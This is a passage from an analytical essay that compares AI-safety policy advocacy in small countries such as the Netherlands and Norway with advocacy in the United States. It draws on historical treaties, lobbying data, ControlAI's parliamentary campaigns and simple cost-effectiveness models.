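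Later summits were less ambitious. The United States and Britain refused to sign even the Paris declaration, which said little about catastrophic risk. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi that focused on spreading AI's benefits. Franklin (2026), who favours diplomacy by middle powers, considers progress since Bletchley unconvincing and notes that Washington declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that many governments support.

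At the UN, Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Smaller countries can therefore set up an institution over Washington's objection. But the panel covers only non-military AI, and its reports are not allowed to prescribe policies. It is most likely to lower risk by giving governments a shared account of the dangers, which could take years to affect what developers do.

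The network of safety institutes includes the United States but not China. Its members have run joint tests on the same models, including tests of AI agents and of models in several languages, to learn why their results differ. If the American institute adopts a better test from Singapore or Japan, that test could affect how an American developer evaluates its next model. Smaller states could plausibly gain influence this way, but a member that finds a problem can't use the network to make a developer fix it.

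Singapore brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries in April 2025, including researchers from American developers and Chinese universities. The resulting Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. The participants did not sign for their governments, which probably made agreement easier. It's hard to show that any laboratory started a project because of the document, though researchers who met in Singapore may work together more easily later.

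*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that the United States and China may need certificates and audits from a country both trust, because they can't easily verify each other's claims about AI. South Korea, Singapore and India could gain influence by providing these, as long as they avoid committing too closely to either side. The theory fits what a treaty would need better than it fits events so far, since neither superpower has accepted a third country as the judge of its frontier models.

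Franklin thinks worsening relations between Europe and the United States could help, because China may take European governments more seriously when they no longer seem to speak for Washington. If China then accepted some safety measures, American supporters of caution could argue that such measures don't make a country uncompetitive. A new US president might also be more willing to join after 2028. These steps may come too late if the decisive period ends by then.

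The two superpowers can also talk without a broker. Their 2026 dialogue grew out of their own trade consultations. Switzerland hosted American and Chinese officials for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which Franklin says produced little. A neutral host is convenient when both sides want to meet outside their own countries, but it doesn't change what they want.

### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

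Ireland had no nuclear weapons and belonged to no military alliance when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed in 1958 that the UN act to stop more countries from getting them. He withdrew most of his first draft after many countries abstained, but kept proposing new versions. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not acquire them. Those ideas became the core of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, with Aiken the first minister to sign.

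This is probably the best historical evidence for diplomacy by small states. Ireland kept a proposal under discussion for years, so the text was available when the superpowers wanted a deal, but it could not make them want one. The treaty had to wait until the United States and the Soviet Union settled their disagreement over American nuclear weapons in Europe. China's first nuclear test in 1964 and fears of a West German bomb also gave them their own reasons to agree. Without Aiken, they might have agreed on something similar, perhaps later.

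The treaty was also easier for the superpowers to accept than a halt to frontier AI would be. It mainly stopped other countries from getting what the superpowers already had, and committed the superpowers only to pursuing disarmament talks in good faith. An AI treaty that let the United States and China continue while everyone else stopped would be closer to what Aiken achieved, but it would leave most of the risk in place. Even with superpower support, the nuclear treaty came ten years after the first Irish proposal.

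### The landmine ban

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines by the end of 1997. Campaigners and a group of smaller countries, including Norway, Austria and South Africa, drafted a treaty outside the usual UN forum, where any country could block agreement. By the deadline, 122 governments had signed. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

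The United States, China and Russia never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ban still did a great deal of good, because its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. It may also have influenced the United States, which mostly stopped using these mines and at times allowed them only for the defence of South Korea. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the treaty, since Washington had already suspended exports in 1992. American policy has also changed between presidents, and in 2024 the United States supplied mines to Ukraine.

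The landmine ban was useful without the great powers because many of the countries that signed it had mines to destroy, but Norway and Kenya have no frontier AI training runs to stop. Mines were also a minor part of American military power, whereas a government that believes superintelligence could decide its future has far more reason to ignore an unwelcome treaty. The proposed coalition therefore relies on economic penalties, where Axworthy relied on shame. The landmine ban does show that willing governments can move quickly, in about 14 months, when they don't wait for everyone.

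Governments that willingly banned frontier training might still lift the ban if they came to see such training as necessary for their defence. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states similarly decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

### Norway's money in Washington

A small country can also pay people in the United States to influence American policy. In a September 2014 investigation, the *New York Times* published the terms of an agreement under which Norway would pay the Center for Global Development $5 million to lobby officials at the White House, the Treasury and Congress on aid. Norway had committed at least $24 million to Washington research groups over about four years.

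The agreement caused controversy because think tanks present themselves as independent. Several lawyers thought some think tanks might have to register as agents of foreign governments, as lobbyists for foreign states do. The centre denied that its donors controlled its conclusions. In January 2015 the House of Representatives began requiring outside witnesses at its hearings to disclose relevant funding from foreign governments.

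The $5 million was a small sum for a government as rich as Norway's, and it bought access to officials whom Norwegian diplomats might have struggled to reach as often. But an agreement to lobby is evidence only of effort, and it is hard to tell what the money changed. A government that spent the same amount lobbying on AI would also face opponents with much more money, since Alex Bores's opponents spent more than that on one primary.

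A Dutch grant to an American group that campaigned for a frontier AI law could easily backfire, since opponents could call the law foreign influence and cite the grant contract as evidence. Open grants for testing methods or incident data would be safer, because American officials could use the results without adopting a Dutch position. A private foundation could fund the same research and attract less suspicion, and an American foundation would avoid most of the problem. The civil servant in The Hague could learn from Norway's example that Americans who want a Dutch idea for their own reasons may be best placed to use it in Congress.

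## How easily, and how soon, extra effort changes policy in each place

The main reason to expect a larger Δp, the rise in the chance that a government adopts a policy, in a smaller country is that its legislators are easier to reach. Norway paid $5 million for help in reaching officials in Washington, while a Norwegian with an idea about AI can probably meet a member of parliament in Oslo at almost no cost. But a legislator who agrees with a visitor may still have no power over the policy.

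### People per legislator

The Norwegian group that argued for working in small countries pointed out that each legislator there represents fewer people. In 1972, the political scientist Rein Taagepera described how the number of seats in a national assembly is roughly the cube root of the population. A country of P people therefore has about P ÷ P^(1/3) = P^(2/3) people per seat, so a country with an eighth of another's population has about a quarter as many people per seat.

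The advantage is uneven, as these rounded figures for lower chambers show.

| Chamber | Seats | People per seat |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's parliament (a single chamber) | 169 | 33,000 |
| British House of Commons | 650 | 107,000 |
| Dutch House of Representatives | 150 | 120,000 |
| New York State Assembly | 150 | 130,000 |
| California State Assembly | 80 | 490,000 |
| US House of Representatives | 435 | 780,000 |

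A Dutch legislator represents more people than a British one, although Britain has nearly four times the population. The number of people per legislator in the Netherlands is also close to New York's, and New York has already passed a law that binds frontier developers. It is therefore useful to compare access to Dutch legislators with access to New York's state legislators as well as to members of Congress.

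The number of people per seat measures how many constituents might want a legislator's time. It leaves out the lobbyists who also want that time, and it doesn't measure the legislator's power. In the Netherlands, ministries write most bills, and governing parties usually vote for what their coalition has agreed. The chair of an American committee can rewrite a bill or refuse to advance it, so one meeting with a chair may be worth many with Dutch legislators.

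### Small elites and high trust

The Norwegian group also argued that politicians and lobbyists in small countries tend to know each other, so a newcomer who meets a few of them can reach nearly everyone. Iceland's parliament has 63 members. In Norway, every prime minister in the 30 years before 2021 had belonged to a party's youth wing, and youth politicians are easier to meet than ministers.

A small circle of policymakers can also shut people out. A campaigner who offends one Icelandic party leader has few others to try, while an American who gets nowhere with one committee can go to the other chamber or to a state. One reader of the group's argument suspected that Nordic ministries already have so many capable planners that outsiders would mostly distract them. The group replied that outsiders could bring specialist knowledge the ministries lack, which is probably still true for frontier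 AI in many countries.

The evidence on trust is less relevant to persuading a government. More than 60 percent of people in the Nordic countries think most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia, according to the World Values Survey. The group reasoned that governments in trusting societies can more easily carry out and keep reforms with distant benefits. This might help a Norwegian AI law survive the next election, but it is only a weak reason to expect parliament to pass one. Norway's tradition of consensus has a similar drawback. Six of its seven main parties backed a national climate settlement, which should help it last, but a campaigner who needs six parties has more people to persuade.

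People in Switzerland, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries are also the most likely to feel they have a say in what their government does, according to the OECD. That feeling may reflect real influence or general contentment with the government.

### What research on lobbying finds

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). About 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage, which hinders people who want new duties for AI developers and helps those who want to stop Congress from overriding state laws.

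Campaign donations seem to buy access. In a 2016 experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who had donated to campaigns. It told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

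Comparisons between political systems are rarer. Mahoney (2007) interviewed 149 lobbyists about 47 issues in Washington and Brussels. More of those in Brussels got part of what they wanted, while outcomes in Washington more often had clear winners and losers. This could favour the EU for someone who would accept a partial safety rule, but the EU is not a small state. Junk (2019) studied lobbying on 50 issues in five European countries, including Denmark and the Netherlands, but asked which kinds of coalition succeed. No published study appears to have measured whether the same campaign is more likely to succeed in a small country than in a large one.

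The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from ControlAI, the advocacy group that helped design the middle-power treaty. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, one employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Over a similar period, the equivalent of 1.2 employees in the United States met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. That is about 133 lawmakers per person-year in Canada and 20 in the United States, a ratio of nearly seven to one.

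If meetings with congressional staff count too, the American figure rises to at least 100 offices per person-year, and most of the Canadian advantage disappears. Staff write much of the legislation, so meetings with them should count heavily. The two employees may also have differed in skill. Still, it seems easier to get a meeting in Ottawa, but the difference may be too small to make up for how little authority Canada has over frontier developers.

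### How crowded each place is

Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In early 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Some of this money may help safety advocates, since Anthropic's lobbying covered AI safety standards, among other subjects (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

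Nearly as much money went into the midterm elections. NDTV Profit reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, spent at least $54 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that CNBC, using official filings, counted about $78.5 million spent on federal candidates by 20 October.

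Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Those rates are a poor guide to influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Alex Bores's loss in New York is better evidence. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice as much as the network opposing him spent, and he still lost by 39 percent to 35.

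Brussels is crowded with lobbyists too. The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying there, according to campaign groups cited in Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* gives €73 million for 2026, but that covers only the large companies. An earlier count of €67 million, in Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025), included only organisations with lobbying budgets of at least €1 million. The €151 million comes to about €210,000 for each member of the European Parliament, while AI lobbying in Washington comes to about $240,000 for each member of Congress. The European figure covers every subject on which technology companies lobby, so the AI share must be lower.

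lgonza found at least 530 meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the ministry responsible for AI, industry had almost nine meetings for every one that anybody else had.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the money or staff devoted to AI safety policy in each country. Government testing institutes publish some budgets, but most of that money pays for research. ControlAI had about three policy advisers in Britain, and ControlAI (2026) reports one employee each in Canada and Germany. These figures cover only one organisation, so they don't show how many people in Berlin or Ottawa already work on AI safety policy.

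### When a field is empty for a reason

A simple model shows why crowding might matter. Suppose a proposal's chance of adoption equals its supporters' share of everyone working for or against it. With 100 supporters and 300 opponents in Washington (invented figures), the chance is 25 percent, and one more supporter raises it by about 0.19 percentage points. With 3 supporters and 9 opponents in The Hague (also invented), the chance is also 25 percent, but one more supporter raises it by 5.8 points, about 30 times as much.

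The real difference is probably much smaller, because Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explain so little about who wins. The model also assumes a fixed number of opponents, but a policy area can have few opponents only because nothing in it threatens anyone yet. A Dutch proposal that placed no burden on OpenAI would attract few opponents, while one that forced it to delay releasing an AI model could bring in lobbyists from Brussels and diplomats from Washington within weeks. Canada's tax on technology companies attracted the attention of an American president.

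Companies tend to lobby where a decision could cost them money, so the absence of AI lobbyists in Oslo is some evidence that Norway's decisions matter little to frontier developers. But people may also stay away because few foreigners speak Norwegian, or out of habit, since careers advice on AI policy has mostly pointed them towards Washington and London. In that case, a newcomer may find easy gains. Norway's lack of authority is the more likely reason that few people work there on rules for training frontier models, but habit may well be the main reason that few work on early detection of pandemics or grants for safety research.

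### What ControlAI's British campaign achieved

ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it began writing to British legislators in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 of them had signed its statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Its advisers had held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5 percent of the previously uncommitted politicians they met agreed to sign, according to lgonza.

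Three advisers worked for 16 months, which is four person-years, so the rate was about 31 signatures per person-year. The organisation had between 9 and 15 staff in total, who also ran public campaigns and worked in other countries. If all their time counts, the rate falls to between 6 and 10.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and puts its recruitment speed at or near the top. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won about 45 parliamentary supporters a year, while ControlAI won about 94. The comparison deserves some caution, because its writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff founded, as they disclose. Zero Hour also asked legislators to support a particular bill. ControlAI's statement recognises the risk of extinction, which takes some nerve, but on policy it asks only that Britain keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A Labour MP could sign it without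 opposing the party's manifesto.

The signatures were only the first step, meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, according to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government has since rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

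The campaign then sought a ban. ControlAI drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence and restrict the work that leads to it (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

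The campaign has won endorsements, debates and a bill, but no government policy that anyone can clearly trace to it. It mostly reached backbenchers, while industry met the ministers who decide policy. ControlAI says its work in Canada led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. That is a lot for one employee to achieve, but hearings are still far from legislation.

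Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign shows how much time and support further progress can take. The campaign began in May 2005, and the UK Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, the first national law of its kind, in November 2008. But Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and most voters already accepted that climate change was real.

The American equivalent of Sobel's bill came two weeks later, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence on 23 and 24 September. Both are in committee (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). ControlAI's head, Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group had also shown congressional offices a draft, but it is unclear whether this influenced either bill. Although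 access is easier in Britain, supporters of a ban had got about equally far in both countries.

Congress is further along on less sweeping rules. Three bills now in circulation would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*). Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Senate can pass such a bill with 60 votes, but overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. On the seat counts in Lau and colleagues, an override would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat votes in favour. A sympathetic British government could pass a similar law with its ordinary majority, so persuading the prime minister might be enough to get it passed,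 which hundreds of signatures have not achieved.

### Who can use the access

The Norwegian group thinks that people who work on policy have a strong "home turf advantage", because the work depends so much on local contacts and an understanding of the culture. The group gives no figures, but its claim fits what 80,000 Hours says about Washington, where officials often make decisions through informal conversations. 80,000 Hours tells newcomers to expect 20 or 30 introductory chats to get into a new policy circle there. Many American jobs require citizenship, and many jobs elsewhere require the local language. An American who moved to The Hague to influence Dutch policy might need years to learn to read a coalition agreement as easily as a local does.

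ControlAI's numbers don't apply to the civil servant in The Hague. Dutch civil servants normally need their minister's approval to brief members of parliament, so she can't meet 100 of them in nine months. Her advantage is that she can write the note her minister reads before meeting OpenAI. To campaign for a law her minister opposed, she would have to resign, which would lose her part of her home advantage.

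A foundation isn't tied to one country. It can pay an American to work on Congress and a Dutch person to work on the Dutch government, and both have the advantage of working in their home country. The Norwegian group therefore advises funders to look for talented people first and let that decide the country. But even a good adviser can do little in a country with no influence over the risk, and a foundation in San Francisco may struggle to tell which Norwegian applicant is any good. Foreigners also may not spend money on American elections, so a Dutch foundation could support research in Washington but could not have funded Alex Bores's campaign.

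A funder can also run the same campaign in several places. If each of five campaigns independently had a 10 percent chance of producing a law (invented figures), the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. In practice the campaigns would not be independent, because American pressure or a lull in incidents could make all five fail.

### How long it takes

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people expect it very soon. Wiblin sees growing evidence that AI could take over all the work of AI research as early as 2027. Miotti says that when the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

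Other estimates are much later. The 2,778 AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a 10 percent chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Much has happened since, so they might well give earlier dates now. But many informed people still see a substantial chance that it will take until the 2040s or later.

How quickly a law passes and takes effect seems to depend more on the institution and on recent events than on the size of the country. California's SB 53 became law about nine months after its introduction, though the governor had vetoed a stronger bill the year before. Britain's climate law took three and a half years from the start of the Big Ask campaign, and the EU took more than five years from proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules for frontier models. Within seven weeks of telling the public about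 the Medicare breach, Australia promised a frontier AI law, but ministers don't expect to introduce it until 2027.

A newcomer also needs time to become useful before any of this starts. The estimates below are rough judgments based on these cases, with time counted from the end of 2026.

| Option | Time until it affects policy | If transformative AI comes by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding experienced people in Washington or the state capitals | Months to two years | Survives |
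| Advising on security or incident response from a post already held in The Hague | Months to two years | Survives, mostly as preparation at home |
| A temporary post at the EU's AI Office | One to two years | May survive |
| Moving to Washington without contacts | Three years or more | Probably too late |
| A Dutch law that a larger government then copies | Five years or more | Too late |
| A middle-power treaty | Five years or more | Too late, unless a disaster speeds it up |
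| Rising from a junior post to the top of a civil service | Fifteen years or more | Far too late |

Of these options, only the last depends on transformative AI arriving after 2040. Befriending members of Norwegian youth parties in the hope that they become ministers, which the Norwegian group recommends, also depends on this. The other options that fail in the 2028 case could still work if transformative AI came in the 2030s, and a Dutch law would have time to show results before anyone had to decide whether to copy it.

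Someone who is unsure when transformative AI will arrive can multiply the value of each option by the chance that it takes effect in time. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance of transformative AI by the end of 2028, 40 percent between 2029 and 2040, and 30 percent later. Work that takes effect at the end of 2028 would be in time in 70 percent of cases, and work that takes effect at the end of 2040 in 30 percent. To be equally valuable, the slower work would have to do about 2.3 times as much good when it is in time.

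People who are already in Washington have some chances to influence policy soon. The White House group that oversees September's accord has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November, so legislatures that were unlikely to pass an AI law in 2026 may have a better chance in 2027.

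Shocks can shorten every delay in the table. Wiblin thinks that the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, and that another incident could make politicians 10 or 100 times as willing to act. He wants people to draft good laws now, while there is time to think. The civil servant in The Hague could do the same for the Netherlands. A Dutch bill on incident reporting might go unused for years, but if an AI agent broke into a Dutch hospital, her minister would probably want such a bill within a week.

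## A worked comparison with numbers

A Dutch bill on incident reporting, ready for the next emergency, and a year of work in a congressional office would each have some value. Comparing them requires estimating how much each lowers the risk. Few people have published such estimates for AI policy, and no published model appears to compare work in the United States with the same work in a smaller country.

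### What others have estimated

The most detailed public model, Neyman's (2025) *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimates how much a donation to Bores's campaign for the US Congress would reduce existential risk, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's future. Neyman gave Bores a 1.6 percent chance of losing the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes and guessed that $300 of advertising would win one more vote. An extra $300,000 would then raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or one point for about $188,000. Neyman thought money was worth 2.5 times as much on the campaign's first day, because a strong start attracts endorsements. He also reduced the estimated effect by 10 percent in case the donations provoked opponents into spending more. With both adjustments, each point costs about $85,000.

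He then estimated the value of a win. In his view, existential risk differs by 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government makes wise or unwise decisions about AI. Congress accounts for about 10 percent of the government's influence, Bores might make Congress 2 percent better, and his possible later jobs, such as cabinet secretary, double the total:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

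A first-day donation of $85,000 would therefore have lowered existential risk by about two in a million. A reader of Neyman's post converted this to $4–5 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduction, far below the $100 million the reader had seen as the threshold for a good bet. The reader also called public calculations this thorough "vanishingly rare".

The half of the model about winning votes is much better supported than the half about risk. MichaelDickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the half about votes and estimated with 50 percent confidence that a percentage point costs between $36,000 and $380,000. He did not check the half about risk, which he considered much harder. The 5, 10 and 2 percent in that half are one person's judgments, and if each is three times too high, the estimated benefit is 27 times too high.

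The election also showed how quickly such numbers can go out of date. Two months before the vote, Neyman (2026), in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, estimated that $3,500 would raise Bores's chances by a little over 0.01 percentage points, or roughly $350,000 per point, four times the original cost. He had expected some increase because the first-day bonus was gone, but outside groups had also spent far more than he expected, which made each extra dollar less useful. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* counts more than $27 million from AI-related groups on both sides by the time Bores lost.

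The closest thing to a comparison of places is the Effective Institutions Project's *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement* (2022), which scored 41 governments, companies and other bodies. Its framework combines the likelihood of a catastrophe over the next century, the share of that risk an institution can influence, how far a large, well-designed effort could improve the outcome, and how much of the improvement would happen anyway. Suppose the total risk is 8 percent, an institution can influence a tenth of it, the effort would cut that part by 30 percent, and a third of the cut would happen anyway (only the 8 percent is the project's figure). The effort could then reduce the total risk by at most 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.3 × ⅔, or 0.16 percentage points.

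In one estimate, ten institutions accounted for more than 70 percent of the possible reduction in existential risk: Alphabet, Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the Executive Office of the President, the National Security Council, the US Congress, the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party and the European Union. No smaller country made the list except through the EU. This weakly supports the case for working on the superpowers and the developers. The exercise took only 250 to 300 hours, and 24 of the 41 profiles relied on desk research by people with no special knowledge of the institution. It also covered every existential risk, not just those from AI, and estimated what a huge effort could achieve, which may be a poor guide to what one more person adds.

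In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers the total budget instead. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to avert it could make sense, depending on how effective the spending is. Someone choosing between countries needs to know that effectiveness, which Jones has to assume.

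### A simple model of size

The following model is original to this comparison and only illustrative. It assumes that the policies of countries with larger economies matter more but are harder to change. The value of changing a policy grows as the size of the country's economy to the power a, and the ease of changing it falls as that size to the power b.

Let the United States be n times as large as the other country, and set both the value and the ease of changing American policy at 1. A policy in the smaller country is worth n^(−a), and the same effort is n^b times as likely to change it. In the basic formula, the first is ΔR and the second is Δp, so

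impact in the smaller country ÷ impact in the United States = n^b × n^(−a) = n^(b − a)

The smaller country wins when b is greater than a.

A country with an economy one-fiftieth the size of the United States' has a GDP of about $640 billion, roughly the same as Norway's or Singapore's. If b is 1, its policies are 50 times as easy to change as those of the United States.

| a | Value of its policy (US = 1) | Better option | Policies that might fit |
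|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Smaller country, 50 times better | A vote where every state has one |
| 1 | 1/50 | Tie | Research grants, protection of residents |
| 1.5 | 1/354 | United States, about 7 times better | Rules that rely on a country's market |
| 2 | 1/2,500 | United States, 50 times better | Rules for training frontier models |

Norway's vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as the American one, so a is 0 for anything that depends only on votes. The Norwegian vote is then a target 50 times better than the American one, but both votes may be worth almost nothing compared with an American export control. The model compares the same kind of policy in two places, so it can't be used to rank one kind of policy against another.

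Research grants fit a = 1 if, as Schubert reasons, their value grows in proportion to the size of the country that pays. Defences that mostly protect a country's own residents also fit a = 1, because a country with 50 times as many people has 50 times as many to protect. For rules that rely on a market, a is probably above 1, because fifty small countries acting separately could achieve less than one country of their combined size.

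The model overstates the value of work on training rules in small countries. Nobody trains frontier models in Norway, so the direct value of a Norwegian rule is zero, not 1/2,500. The model also gives an implausible result for China. China's economy is about two-thirds as large as the American one, so with a = 1.5 and b = 1, work there would be about 80 percent as valuable as work in the United States. That could be right for some Chinese citizens, but a Dutch civil servant has almost no way to change Chinese policy.

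### What would reverse the ranking

Take the case in which the United States is about seven times better (a = 1.5, b = 1). The Dutch economy is roughly one twenty-fifth the size of the American one, so for the Netherlands the American advantage is the square root of 25, or five. Any one of these changes could remove the advantage:

| Change | Break-even for a country 1/50 the size of the US | Break-even for the Netherlands |
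|---|---|---|
| Leverage beyond what size suggests | 7.1 times | 5 times |
| Chance that the policy spreads to a superpower | 1.7 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Greater personal effectiveness at home | 7.1 times | 5 times |

Leverage multiplies the value of the smaller country's policy, so working on that policy breaks even when the leverage equals the American advantage. On paper, ASML gives the Netherlands more than enough leverage.

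It is less clear whether the Dutch government would use that leverage. Suppose it adopts a policy of withholding machines if a developer starts an especially dangerous training run. To use invented figures, say the policy is worth 100 times what the country's size suggests if the government carries out the threat, and only what its size suggests if the government gives in to American pressure. The policy then beats an American one if the government is more than about 4 percent likely to carry out the threat. But ministers would probably be much more reluctant to adopt this policy than an ordinary one. If it is ten times as hard to get adopted, the likelihood has to be about 50 percent, which seems far too high for a government that relies on American military protection.

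The break-even for policy diffusion is lower than one might expect. Here q covers only the chance that a superpower copies the policy. Assume that the copy is worth as much as a change in American policy. The smaller country's score becomes n^b × (n^(−a) + q), which equals 1 when

q = n^(−b) − n^(−a)

For a country one-fiftieth the size of the United States, that is 1/50 − 1/354, or about 1.7 percent. The Netherlands needs a higher q because the model assumes that its government is harder to influence than Norway's.

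A q of 1.7 percent is harder to reach than it may sound, because q has to be counterfactual, like the rest of the formula. A Norwegian reporting law that raised the chance of an American one from 20 to 21 percent would have a q of only 1 percent. If half of the copies would come too late to help, the break-even q doubles to about 3.4 percent.

The Effective Institutions Project estimated how much value a policy gained when other places copied it. In 2019 Zürich voters passed a ballot initiative that roughly doubled the city's foreign aid to about $8 million a year and required the city to consider cost-effectiveness. Two other Swiss initiatives copied the idea, and these added an estimated 50 to 150 percent of the original's value. Even 150 percent would only multiply a policy's value by 2.5, well short of the 7.1 that a small country needs in this model, so a policy that spreads only among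 small places would rarely match an American one.

For many people, personal effectiveness alone could make up the difference. Suppose the civil servant in The Hague has five years to give and would need three of them to become useful in Washington. She would have two useful years there and five at home, or 2.5 times as many at home. If her weaker contacts and knowledge also made each American year half as productive (another invented figure), she would get five times as much done at home, which is exactly her break-even point.

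Leverage and personal effectiveness multiply, so neither has to be enough on its own to break even. Someone who is three times as effective in a smaller country as in Washington would do slightly better there if the country had 2.5 times the leverage its size suggests. These estimates deserve some suspicion, though, because a person who wants to stay at home can make several slightly generous guesses that multiply into a large apparent advantage for staying.

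### Adding the possibility of harm

Leicht's warning that foreign rules discredit safety policy in America fits into the model as a negative term. Let k be the chance that the smaller country's policy stops an American policy of the kind it might otherwise have inspired. Its score is then

n^b × (n^(−a) + q − k)

For a country one-fiftieth the size of the United States, q now has to exceed k by 1.7 percentage points for work there to be as good as work in the United States. If q is 3 percent and k is 1 percent, work there is slightly better. If k is 2 percent, it is about two-thirds as good, and if k is 4 percent, it does more harm than good. The small country's policy has only 1/354 of the direct value of an American one, so even a small chance of backlash can outweigh it. This is a good reason to prefer policies for which k is close to zero, such as grants for open research, when nobody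 can estimate q.

Work in Washington can also do harm. If a quarter of the changes an extra person causes are harmful, and each does as much harm as a helpful change does good, the net benefit is half what it would be if every change helped (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5). The American advantage then falls from about seven times to about 3.5 times. This assumes that work in the smaller country does no harm, which may not be true.

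Users of the Effective Institutions Project's framework estimate harm separately, including the chance that a failed attempt makes reform harder elsewhere. In the Zürich case, the possible loss was estimated at a tiny fraction of the possible gain, because nobody else was planning a campaign that a failure could ruin.

Neyman's original model of the Bores campaign had no term for the harm of losing. In his update, Neyman wrote that the group opposing Bores wanted to make an example of him, and that contacts in Washington said members of Congress were already being advised to avoid pro-safety positions. Bores himself warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). If donations made him more prominent without winning him the seat, they may have added to this deterrent effect. It is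 hard to tell how much, because he was an underdog from the start and the winner promised not to take his cues from the AI companies on either side.

### Dividing a budget

How a foundation should divide its budget depends on how quickly returns diminish in each place. One way to model this is to assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of spending on an option adds the same amount of good. The second million dollars then adds as much as the next two million.

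Suppose option i has weight wᵢ and receives xᵢ dollars. The foundation wants to maximise the sum of wᵢ ln xᵢ with a fixed budget. At the best split, an extra dollar does the same amount of good whichever option receives it, so wᵢ/xᵢ is the same for every option and spending is proportional to weight.

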